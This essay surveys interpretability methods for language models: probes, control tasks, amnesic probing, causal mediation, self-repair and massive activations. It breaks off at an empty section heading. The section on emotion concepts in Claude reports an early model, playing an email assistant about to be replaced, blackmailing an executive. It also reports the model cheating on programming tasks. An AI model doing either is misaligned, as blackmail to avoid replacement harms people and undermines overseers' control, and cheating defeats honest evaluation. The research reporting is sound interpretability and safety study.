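Othello-GPT's board states resemble beliefs, since they depend on the moves so far and guide the next prediction. But the network's task does not seem to require representing hypothetical boards, so it is hard to say what would make these states beliefs rather than suppositions. A language model must process stories, lies and hypothetical questions, which makes the distinction more important and harder to draw. Some researchers look for a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones, but such a direction would not identify states that function as desires.

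Chalmers's long-term goal is "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the record might show the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Current methods are far from this. Researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome would probably give both answers.

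Piccinini doubts that sentences express well what neural states represent, because these states usually don't take part in the explicit inferences that sentences do. Chalmers allows for this by including attitudes to contents that are not like sentences. A map in a mouse's brain can misrepresent where something is, even if no sentence captures everything the map represents.

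## Testing whether a state represents something

Theories of content explain what would make an internal state represent nouns or dogs, but an analyst also needs experiments that could prove such a claim false. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria. A pattern of activations represents a property if:

1. it carries information about the property;
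2. the system uses that information to do its task;
3. it can misrepresent the property, at least in principle.

A state that only carries information about something represents it in the loose sense. Evidence that the network uses this information, and that the state can misrepresent, brings the claim much closer to the strict sense. Harding doesn't offer these criteria as a full theory of content, and they don't guarantee that a state has exactly one content.

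### Probes and information

To build a probe for nouns and verbs, an analyst starts with sentences in which people have labelled every word. The analyst runs the model on these sentences, records the activation vector at each word, and trains a small classifier to predict the labels from the vectors, keeping the model's own weights fixed. For each word, the classifier outputs two probabilities, such as 0.9 for noun and 0.1 for verb. The analyst then tests the classifier on vectors it was not trained on.

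Let Z be the property and h the activation vector. The entropy H(Z) measures, in bits, how uncertain the label is before anyone looks at the vector, and H(Z|h) measures how uncertain it remains afterwards. The difference is the mutual information:

I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h).

Nobody can measure H(Z|h) directly, since that would take the best possible way of reading the vector. But a probe sets a limit on it. The probe's loss on a word is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct label, and on average this loss can't be lower than H(Z|h). Therefore

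I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − average loss.

If nouns and verbs are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe that always gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.15 bits, so the vector carries at least 0.85 bits about the label. Harding considers the information criterion satisfied if an analyst can find a probe whose loss on new data is below some threshold.

If a probe fails to find a property, that is weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it, because a different probe might succeed. On Othello-GPT, for example, linear probes for black and white discs failed, while non-linear ones succeeded. Finding the property is also weaker evidence of representation than it seems. Activations preserve most of the information in the input, so a powerful enough probe could extract almost any property that one could work out from the text.

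### When the probe learns the property itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this problem. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, using probes that assigned each word one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "waltzes" might always count as a preposition. ELMo's training would not have taught it these tags, so a probe could get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

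| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units learned arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. When the task was instead to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, the same kind of probe did slightly better with random answers (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%).

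Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but they were less selective on the first (26.0, compared with 31.4). They may have been more accurate on the first layer only because it makes it easier to tell which word is present.

Low selectivity doesn't always mean that a probe is bad, though. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags are unlike real grammar. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but its random tag never changes, so the ideal probe for the control task is one that only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity seems misleading. A probe that works by prompting a language model scored 74.48% on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on real ones. This would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although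 another test in the same study had suggested the opposite. One explanation is that the activations already identify the word, which is all that the random tag depends on.

Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to whichever shortcut they are concerned about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a state from a model's written reasoning will recover the correct answer when patched in elsewhere. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well using only a state's position in the reasoning. The control probes are therefore trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed their controls, so they must use some information besides position. The average margin was 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and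 perfection scores 1.

Even when the information is in the activations, it may come from simple word associations. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated several well-known probing studies with static vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers computed from the words that tend to appear near a given word or name. Probes on the activations of Llama-2-7B explained 82% of the variation in the years when historical figures died, and probes on static vectors for the same people's Wikipedia entries explained 80%. For the latitude and longitude of places, probes on the model's activations did clearly better, explaining about 90% compared with 79%. But when Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the training data, no probe located its places better than guessing their average position would, a result that would not be expected if the probes were decoding a map-like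 representation.

### Removing the information

Harding's test for whether a model uses information about a property is to intervene on the activation vector for a single input. The intervention must make the vector less informative about the property without changing the other information it carries. If the model's output then gets worse by the task's standard, the model was using the information.

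The difficulty is that nobody knows how the later layers read the vector. An analyst can follow all the arithmetic, but no step in it bears the label "noun or verb". Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for the later layers. If those layers are linear, the stand-ins should be linear too, and among equally successful probes the simpler ones are more plausible. Control tasks help by excluding probes that memorise, on the assumption that the later layers don't read the property that way either. (This assumption seems less safe for large language models, which memorise a great deal.)

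Researchers can use a probe as a stand-in for a model's later layers or to find where in the model a property is easiest to read. For the second purpose, a very simple linear probe may be the best tool, even if the later layers read the property non-linearly.

For an example, take BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and suppose it has to judge whether sentences are grammatical. It gives "Mary played waltzes on the piano" a 95% probability of being grammatical. At the word "waltzes", a successful probe outputs (0.9, 0.1) for noun and verb. The entropy of this output is

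−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

An *ablate* intervention changes the vector so that this entropy rises. At the extreme, the probe's output becomes (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two labels. The entropy must rise for every successful stand-in, because otherwise the later layers might still read the property in a way the intervention missed. The outputs of probes for other properties, such as whether the word is plural, must stay nearly the same, which Harding calls the *control* condition.

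If BERT was using the noun-or-verb information, its judgement must now get worse. The probability it gives to "grammatical" might fall from 95% to 70%. If the probability stays at 95%, BERT was not using this information from this state on this sentence, however accurate the probe is.

Changing the probe's output to (0.1, 0.9) would not be ablation, because the entropy would again be 0.47 bits. By this measure the vector would be as informative as before, but the information would now be false.

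### The case of "waltzes"

A *modify* intervention moves the outputs of the stand-in probes towards an answer the analyst chooses, again without disturbing other properties. Harding uses this to test for error in the example "John danced waltzes across the room." Suppose BERT wrongly rates this sentence as ungrammatical, and an analyst suspects that the model is treating "waltzes" as a verb, which would be ungrammatical straight after "danced". The probe's output at "waltzes" is (0.1, 0.9), which fits this suspicion.

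But the error could be in the probe. To check, the analyst applies a *correct* intervention, which is a modify intervention towards the true answer, here (1, 0). Harding measures how far a probe's output is from the truth by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is −log₂ of the probability given to "noun". If the intervention changes the output to (0.9, 0.1), the divergence falls from 3.32 bits to 0.15. If BERT's probability for "grammatical" then rises, say from 30% to 80%, the state misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb. If it doesn't rise, that explanation is wrong for this state, and the analyst has to look for another cause.

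This improves on correlation, which would let us say that the state correctly indicates "verb, or noun that looks like a verb". The standard of error still comes from the task, as it did in Shea's networks.

A further modify intervention would make the result more convincing. In "John waltzes across the room", "waltzes" is a verb, so pushing its vector towards "noun" should make BERT rate the sentence as less grammatical. If the rating goes up here too, the intervention probably just makes BERT favour the answer "grammatical", whatever the sentence.

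The "waltzes" case also shows a problem with the test for use. Ablating the noun-or-verb information in the original sentence would move the probe's output from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.5, 0.5). That is closer to the truth, so BERT's judgement would probably improve. By Harding's definition, BERT would then not be using the information on this sentence, even though the information causes the mistake. The obvious remedy is to test for use on sentences the model gets right.

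An analyst could instead copy in the vector for "waltzes" from a sentence that BERT handles well. Harding points out that this requires assuming that BERT represents the word correctly in that sentence and that the two vectors otherwise encode the same information.

### Information that makes no difference

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information about a property from BERT's vectors. They trained a linear probe for the property, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new probes until none did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Since any large change to a vector can make predictions worse, they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

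BERT's accuracy at predicting words was about 94% before any deletion. Its vectors have 768 entries.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy, property deleted | Word accuracy, random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
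| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Phrase boundaries meet the information criterion but seem to fail the use criterion. A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the same answer, but deleting this information did not lower the model's performance. Deleting information about the 12 parts of speech lowered performance by 32 points, compared with 4 or 5 points for deleting random directions. Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy had essentially no correlation with how much deleting the property lowered performance.

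BERT may still use phrase boundaries despite this result. Its input in this experiment included the word it had to predict, which is why accuracy was so high to begin with. Elazar and colleagues also ran a version with the word masked, as it usually is in BERT's training. Deleting phrase starts then lowered accuracy by 0.82 points, compared with 0.25 for random directions, and deleting phrase ends lowered it by 1.52 points, compared with 0.44. These effects are small, but they are consistent with the boundaries mattering a little.

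Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT might also use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. The method removes only what linear probes can find. Harding notes that a non-linear probe can still recover a property afterwards, so a later non-linear computation might recover it too.

### Several contents on one vehicle

Deleting grammatical dependencies removed 738 of the vector's 768 directions. To check whether this also destroyed other information, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model as extra input and retrained the step that predicts the word. Accuracy recovered completely for the 12 parts of speech but reached only 73.8% for dependencies, so deleting dependencies must have destroyed other information too. With the word masked, deleting dependencies left accuracy at 4.67%, the same as deleting random directions.

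Removing one content can damage another even when the edit changes only one direction. Suppose the first entry of a two-entry vector is positive for nouns and negative for verbs. A later layer adds 0.6 times the first entry to 0.8 times the second, and classifies the word as plural if the sum is positive and singular if it is negative. For the vector (2, −1), the sum is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so the layer classifies the word as plural. Setting the first entry to zero removes the noun-or-verb information, but it also changes the sum to −0.8, so the layer now classifies the word as singular.

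Harding describes how removing one kind of information could mislead an analyst if the intervention also damages another. BERT has to fill in the verb in "The man with the children … at us", and it correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". An analyst who thinks that BERT uses the number of the nouns removes that information from the vector, and the two verbs become about equally likely, as the analyst predicted. But the intervention may also have scrambled the vector's information about the sentence's grammatical structure. BERT might need that information to find the subject, so its loss alone could explain the result.

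This problem is distinct from correlation between properties. In the two-entry example, it would arise even if being a noun and being plural were statistically independent in the language. Conversely, two properties that usually occur together could have separate vehicles, and an analyst could then remove one without affecting the other.

### All probes and all other properties

Taken literally, the ablate condition covers every suitable probe and the control condition covers every other property, so no experiment could verify either. Harding replies that experiments can approximate both.

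An analyst can train several probes and treat them as a sample of the ways later layers might read the state. This takes little compute, because the large model doesn't have to run again for each new probe. The analyst can also switch off random parts of the vector while training a probe, a technique from Mycal Tucker and colleagues. If the same information is present in several places, this makes the probe more likely to find all of them.

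The analyst has to choose which other properties to control for. Harding recommends including every property in any plausible explanation of the model's behaviour, since controlling for an irrelevant property does no harm. To protect properties that nobody has thought of, the analyst can choose the intervention that changes the vector least. Some side effects are inevitable, so the analyst can compare them with the side effects of random changes of the same size.

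On this approach, representation is a matter of degree, and the threshold depends on what the analyst wants to explain. If two properties are so closely correlated that no intervention can change one without changing the other, Harding allows that there may be no fact about which of them the state represents.

This seems a reasonable answer, since every science controls for a finite list of confounders. The weakest part is the advice to keep changes small, because later layers may respond strongly to a small change in one direction and not at all to a large change in another. If the state is in an early layer, there is a further complication, because other parts of the model may compensate for the damage, or the altered vector may be so unusual that the model behaves strangely. Harding suggests checking how the intervention changes the prediction that can be read from each later layer, not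 just the final output.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) is a good case for the criteria because it combines reading a large model's internal states with intervening on them. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories in which characters experience each of 171 emotions, from "happy" to "brooding", then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations. They computed each emotion vector by subtracting the average activation for the other emotions' stories from the average for that emotion's stories, and removing patterns common in neutral text. The researchers do not claim that the model feels anything.

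The evidence that the state carries information about the emotion is strong, but not because of the stories. The model that wrote them had to avoid the emotion's name and its synonyms, but a story about grief still contains other words associated with grief. Barenholtz tested how well such words identify the emotion, using 709 stories about 12 emotions that another model had written from the same instructions. Averages of static word vectors matched 41–51% of new stories with the right emotion, compared with 8% for random guessing.

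The results of another test are much harder to explain by vocabulary. A user tells Claude that they have taken a dose of the painkiller Tylenol and asks for advice. The researchers varied only the size of the dose. As it rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the reply, and the "calm" vector became less active. Barenholtz acknowledges that averaged word vectors can't reproduce this. The "afraid" vector therefore carries information about the situation that goes beyond word associations, though that information could concern danger rather than fear.

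The evidence that the model uses its emotion representations comes from steering, which means adding an emotion vector to the activations or subtracting it. The model chose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, which ranged from appealing ones to defrauding elderly people. Adding a vector for a positive emotion while the model read an option made it prefer that option more.

In another test, an early version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had found out that the executive responsible was having an affair. The model blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. Similarly, the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more often on programming tasks that it could not solve honestly, and the "calm" vector made it cheat less often.

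These results leave little doubt that later layers respond to the vectors, but steering is not quite Harding's test for use, which requires removing the state's information about desperation and seeing whether the model does its task worse. Adding desperation is more like a modify intervention. Subtracting the "nervous" vector, which also increased blackmail, is closer to the test, but it might push the state towards the opposite of nervousness instead of making it uninformative. It is also unclear what would count as doing the task worse, since a model that commits less blackmail is a better assistant but may be a less faithful imitation of a desperate character. If use only requires that behaviour changes as one would expect from the supposed content, the study meets the criterion.

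The control condition is harder to assess, because desperation tends to occur together with urgency and high stakes, and adding its vector might also change what the model represents about those. Reassuringly, the "desperate" vector increased cheating even in some cases where the model's written reasoning stayed composed and methodical, so it did more than make the text emotional. The results for anger are harder to interpret. Moderate amounts of the anger vector increased blackmail, but large amounts led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. The model may have acted as an angry person would, or the large amounts may have pushed its activations outside their normal range.

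Steering can have severe side effects in other models. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three blind raters agreed that steering between joy and anger changed the tone of a text as intended. Steering towards joy kept the text fluent, but steering towards anger reduced it to garbled profanity, so an analyst could hardly claim that only the emotion had changed.

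*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) includes the kind of comparison with random changes that Harding recommends. In models that process both images and text, emotion vectors selectively changed the models' predictions for the intended emotion. Neither random directions of the same size nor directions at right angles to the emotion vectors reproduced this pattern.

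Whether Claude's emotion vectors can misrepresent remains open, partly because it isn't clear whose emotion they represent. Anthropic describes them as mostly local, meaning that they track the emotion most relevant to the text the model is producing or about to produce. During a story that may be a character's emotion, and afterwards it may be the assistant's. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) notes that Anthropic's study also found separate representations for the emotions of the current speaker and the other speaker.

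A model's internal state can misrepresent a character's emotion. Suppose a man in a story has gone silent out of anger, but the "afraid" vector is active and the model continues the story badly. If replacing "afraid" with "angry" improved the continuation, the state would have misrepresented the man's emotion. It is hard to say what an active "afraid" vector could misrepresent about the assistant, because there is no agreed fact about what the assistant feels.

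If the "afraid" vector represents the danger of a situation, it could also misrepresent that danger, and the Tylenol scenario offers a way to test this. A user might give a dangerous dose in grams instead of milligrams, and the vector's activation might stay low while the model gives a relaxed answer. If raising the activation to its usual level for that dose made the model tell the user to get medical help, the vector would have misrepresented the danger. Anthropic describes no experiment of this kind.

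## Causal mediators and how they are measured

Harding's tests check whether a given state represents a chosen property, such as being a noun. Causal mediation analysis instead starts from a change in the input and identifies which parts of the network carry its effect to the output. The analyst doesn't have to say in advance what those parts represent.

A mediator is a part that passes on the change. The idea comes from statistics, and *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) explains it with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A drug gives some patients headaches, those patients take aspirin, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. The drug therefore affects the disease both directly and through the aspirin, which is the mediator.

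### Total, direct and indirect effects

Take a tiny network with an input x, an internal variable z that copies the input, and an output y = 2z + x. When x is 1, z is also 1 and y is 3. An analyst who changes x from 1 to 0 can measure three effects:

| Effect | x | z | y | Fall from 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total: change the input and let z follow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Indirect: keep the input, but give z the value it would have had | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
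| Direct: change the input, but hold z at its old value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of causal methods in interpretability, write the indirect effect as

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)).

Here m is whatever the analyst measures about the output, z₁ is the value z takes on input x without intervention, and z₂ is the value that replaces it. The "do" marks an intervention. In the example, m is y, so the indirect effect is 3 − 1 = 2.

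The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here because the network is linear. If the output were x × z, the total, direct and indirect effects of the same change would each be 1. So one can't generally read an indirect effect as a share of the total.

An analyst can run a network on the same sentence with and without the change, and so compute these effects for each sentence. In medicine, researchers have to estimate them from groups of patients, because they can't both give a patient the drug and withhold it.

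### Gender bias in GPT-2

Mueller and colleagues credit Vig and colleagues with popularising this approach. Vig and colleagues gave the language model GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that", and divided the probability of "he" as the next word by the probability of "she". In their worked example, the probabilities were 3.1% for "he" and 22.4% for "she", a ratio of about 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. They define an effect as the proportional change in this ratio, so the total effect of changing the word was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

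They did this for 169 professions in 17 sentence templates, replacing the profession with "man" or "woman", whichever went against the stereotype. The average total effect was 112 in the small version of GPT-2 and 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the bias came from training.

The experiment measured a neuron's indirect effect by keeping "nurse" in the sentence and giving that neuron the value it takes when "man" replaces "nurse". Changing only 4% of the neurons together had as much effect as changing all of them, and 57% of that group were in the word embeddings (the starting vectors for the tokens) or the first layer. Most of the other neurons contributed little, and many counteracted the change.

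For attention heads, they used sentences like "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits the nurse, while "was screaming" fits the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and intervened on how strongly each head attended from the pronoun to the earlier words. Intervening on ten heads had the same effect as intervening on all 144, and the first six heads that their search selected were in layers 4 and 5. Of the three heads with the largest effects, one attended to the person who fits the stereotype, one to the words just after that person, and one to the other person.

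These results show that a small part of GPT-2 mediates the effect of changing "nurse" to "man". It is less clear that this part represents gender, because the two words differ in other ways. For instance, "man" doesn't name a job, so a neuron that responds to job words could also have an indirect effect. The concentration of the effect in a few heads also depends on the model and the measure. In a large version of BERT, the effect was concentrated under one way of scoring the continuations but not under another.

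### What to replace

An analyst has to decide how large a piece of the network to treat as one mediator. Mueller and colleagues describe a trade-off between how easy a piece is to test and how easy it is to understand.

| Mediator | Number of candidates | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer or block | dozens | quick to test them all | does many things at once |
| Attention head | 144 in GPT-2 small | shows how information moves between words | usually has several functions |
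| Neuron | many thousands | smallest unit that the network itself supplies | often responds to unrelated things |
| Set of neurons | 2ⁿ for n neurons | can carry something that no single neuron does | too many sets to try |
| Direction | infinite | often easier to interpret | someone has to learn the weights that define it |
| Subspace of several dimensions | infinite | can hold a variable that no single direction captures | usually needs a hypothesis and labelled data |

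The number of sets grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Twenty neurons form more than a million sets, and no analyst could test every set in a real layer.

Mueller and colleagues recommend choosing a mediator to suit the purpose of the study. Layers, heads or neurons may be enough if the goal is only to locate where in the model something happens. Subspaces suit someone who already has a detailed hypothesis about how the model does a task. For someone without one, they suggest starting with directions from an autoencoder, though a person or another model then has to interpret each direction. They also expect better mediators to be found, such as groups of components across several layers, which would include the non-linear steps between them.

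### What to put in its place

The simplest replacement value is zero, but zero has no special meaning for most components, and later layers may rely on a component's usual output as a constant. If a neuron's activation is always between 8 and 10, setting it to zero removes the small variation that might carry information, along with a large constant that carries none.

Replacing the activation with its mean, about 9, removes only the variation. The analyst then has to choose which inputs to average over. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". To answer "Mary", the model has to detect that "John" occurs twice. One name occurs twice in every sentence of this kind, so an average over them would preserve the information that Wang and colleagues wanted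 to remove. They instead averaged over sentences with three different names, with a separate average for each sentence template to keep the grammatical information.

A third option, used by Vig and colleagues, is the value from another input. This is an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a model that is given "The key" and should continue with "is" rather than "are". If the analyst takes a neuron's value from "The keys", only grammatical number has changed, so any effect on the verb must be due to number. Because only number differs, the test misses components that do the same thing for both inputs, such as one that signals to later layers that a subject has just ended.

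Replacing an activation with zero or the mean, by contrast, reveals more of the components that a task depends on, but some of them are of little interest. For example, removing a neuron that detects the word "dog" might make "is" less likely after "The dog", yet this would tell us almost nothing about how the model makes verbs agree with their subjects. All three kinds of replacement can also produce combinations of activations that never occur naturally, which affects how much we can conclude from the results.

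### How to measure the output

The choice of m can change how mediators appear to relate to one another. When Vig and colleagues intervened on the neurons of GPT-2 small one at a time, the indirect effects added up to 4.0, but intervening on all of them at once had an effect of 112.3. They conclude that the neurons act together and amplify one another.

Part of this gap may come from measuring effects as changes in a ratio. If each of 100 neurons multiplies the ratio of "he" to "she" by 1.05, regardless of what the others do, each has an effect of 0.05, and the effects add up to 5. But together the neurons multiply the ratio by 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131.5, so their joint effect is 130.5, even though no neuron influences another. Vig and colleagues also found that the effects of individual attention heads added up to almost their joint effect. One would expect this, because the average total effect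 in those sentences was 0.25, and compounding hardly matters for changes that small. They report that their results were robust to several other measures, however, so the ratio may not explain the whole gap.

Many researchers instead use logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. Wang and colleagues subtracted the logit for "John" from the logit for "Mary". The average difference was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". Because components add their contributions to logits, the effects don't compound in the same way. But the difference wouldn't detect the effect of a head that raises both logits equally, as a head might if it makes the model expect some name or other. Removing that head would greatly reduce the probability of "Mary", which averaged 49%.

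### How to search

An analyst can test every mediator on a finite list, but each one needs a separate run of the model for every input. This is slow for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Attribution patching, a common shortcut, estimates all the effects from a fixed number of runs. It computes how steeply the output rises with each activation and multiplies that slope by the planned change in the activation.

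For y = 2z + x, the estimate is exact because the slope with respect to z is 2 everywhere. For y = z², it can be far off. At z = 1 the slope is 2, so the estimate is that setting z to 0 lowers y by 2, but y actually falls by 1. Mueller and colleagues therefore don't count such methods as strictly causal. The obvious precaution is to use the shortcut to shortlist candidates and then intervene on them.

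Directions and subspaces form a continuous range, so nobody can test them one by one. Some methods learn a subspace by adjusting it until swapping its contents between inputs has the effect that a hypothesis predicts. These methods work well if the hypothesis is good, but they can overfit, and they don't indicate what a better hypothesis would be. Probes and autoencoders find directions without intervening, so the analyst must then test whether those directions are mediators. In *Mechanistic?*, a short history of the field, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) point out that "mechanistic interpretability" in its narrow sense requires causal methods, although many people now use the term for any study of a model's internals.

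Vig and colleagues also tried a greedy search for groups of mediators. It starts with the mediator that has the largest effect, then repeatedly adds the one that most increases the group's effect. This is practical, but it can miss mediators that matter only in combination.

### Mediators that back each other up

Suppose two internal variables, z₁ and z₂, both copy the input, and the output is y = max(z₁, z₂). With an input of 1, the output is 1. Setting either variable alone to 0 changes nothing, because the other is still 1. Each therefore has an indirect effect of zero, although the entire effect of the input passes through the pair. Only setting both to 0 reveals this. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) warns that tests of single components systematically miss causes of this kind, so more data will not solve the problem.

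GPT-2 small seems to contain a real case of components that are needed as a group but not individually. Wang and colleagues found that the model still did well at choosing between "Mary" and "John" when they removed any one MLP block except the first. When they removed all the MLP blocks after the first, it could no longer do the task.

They also found backup components that act only when others fail. In their account, the model's answer comes mainly from three "name mover" heads, which attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. If these heads are removed, other heads that normally do no such copying take over. Removing only the backup heads would therefore have little effect, and removing only the name movers would lead an analyst to underestimate their importance.

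McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this kind of compensation in a model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured how much its output adds directly to the logit of the model's answer, and how far that logit falls when they replace the output with the same layer's output on another prompt. (They call these the layer's direct and total effects, whereas Vig and colleagues use the terms for effects of the input.) On most prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, though one would expect it to be at least as large because the replacement should also disturb later layers.

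The later layers had compensated. A later attention layer contributed more than before, and some late MLP blocks that normally lower the logit of the most likely answer now lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the model, these changes restored about 70% of the loss. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout, a training method that switches off random units, caused backup heads, but this model had been trained without it.

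Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that in several families of models, on ordinary text, later components partly compensate when a single attention head is removed. The amount of compensation varied widely, even for the same head. Later components sometimes made up for almost none of the head's contribution and sometimes for more than all of it, in which case the model did better without the head.

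Possibly 30% of this compensation comes from the normalization step before the logits, in which a transformer divides the final vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the divisor shrinks and the contributions of the remaining components are scaled up. Suppose the correct word has a logit of 15.5, of which a head contributes 0.5. Without the head, 15 remains, but if the divisor shrinks by about 2%, this becomes 15.3. The logit has fallen by 0.2 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output.

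The source of the compensation affects what one can conclude about vehicles. If a backup head starts copying "Mary", the network has a second route for the same information. Compensation from a smaller divisor or a drop in suppression involves no second route. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation for the lost name movers to two heads that normally suppress the names the name movers have copied. These heads have less to suppress once the name movers are gone.

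Analysts can guard against hidden mediators by removing components in groups and by measuring direct contributions. Neither method is complete, since there are too many groups to test and a component can matter without contributing directly. Removing a single component has no effect in the max example, but compensation in real models is usually partial. Removing one component from a real model will therefore often have some effect, though it will understate how much the component matters.

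One neuron can affect a second, and the second can affect the output, without the first affecting the output. *Skill Path* (2024) illustrates this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling down, ducks, and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but did not survive because of the boulder, since without it there would have been no danger. An analyst who has measured each link in a chain of mediators therefore still has to test whether the first mediator affects the output.

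### Massive activations

Researchers can sometimes read too much into a large effect. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that in many language models, a few activations are thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 activations in the residual stream at a middle layer, and at most four of them are massive. The largest is about 2,000, while a typical activation is about 0.2. The massive activations always occur in the same two entries of the vector, at the first token of the text and at the first full stop or line break.

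Sun and colleagues set the massive activations to zero in one early layer and let the rest of the model run. They then measured perplexity, which describes how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. The perplexity of LLaMA2-7B rose from 5.47 to infinity. Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero did not raise it.

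When they then replaced the massive activations with their average values over 100 other texts, the perplexity stayed at 5.47. The averages work just as well because the massive activations hardly vary between texts (the largest was 2,557 on average, with a standard deviation of 141). The massive activations seem to work like the fixed 0.3 in Azhar's output unit, which the network needs to give the right answers but which carries no information about the input. Later layers direct much of their attention to the tokens with massive activations, and what the heads take from these tokens is nearly the same everywhere in the text.

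*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on more models and found large differences. The table gives perplexities on text from Wikipedia.

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13B (Sun and colleagues) | 4.88 | 5,729 | 4.88 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B (Owen and colleagues) | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
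| Falcon-7B (Owen and colleagues) | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Falcon-2-11B (Owen and colleagues) | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 (Owen and colleagues) | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Replacing the massive activations with their averages preserved performance in all five models, but removing the activations made performance collapse in only some of them. Owen and colleagues found no clear sign that predicted which models would collapse.

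A trained model that collapses when its massive activations are removed has come to rely on them, but language modelling in general doesn't require them. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces them to one or two early blocks that add the huge values and a few late blocks that cancel them. In between, the affected tokens have almost constant vectors, which later layers can use as if they were extra weights. Models with a different design can predict text equally well without massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that they don't form when the designers supply explicit constants for the attention heads to use, although Owen and colleagues report that this remedy fails in some architectures.

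However, a massive activation does depend on which token it belongs to. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a single entry in the vector entering one MLP block controls whether massive activations appear. Their presence therefore carries information in a loose sense, such as "start of text" or "first full stop", but this information is the same for nearly every text and is unrelated to what the text is about.

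### Mediators and vehicles

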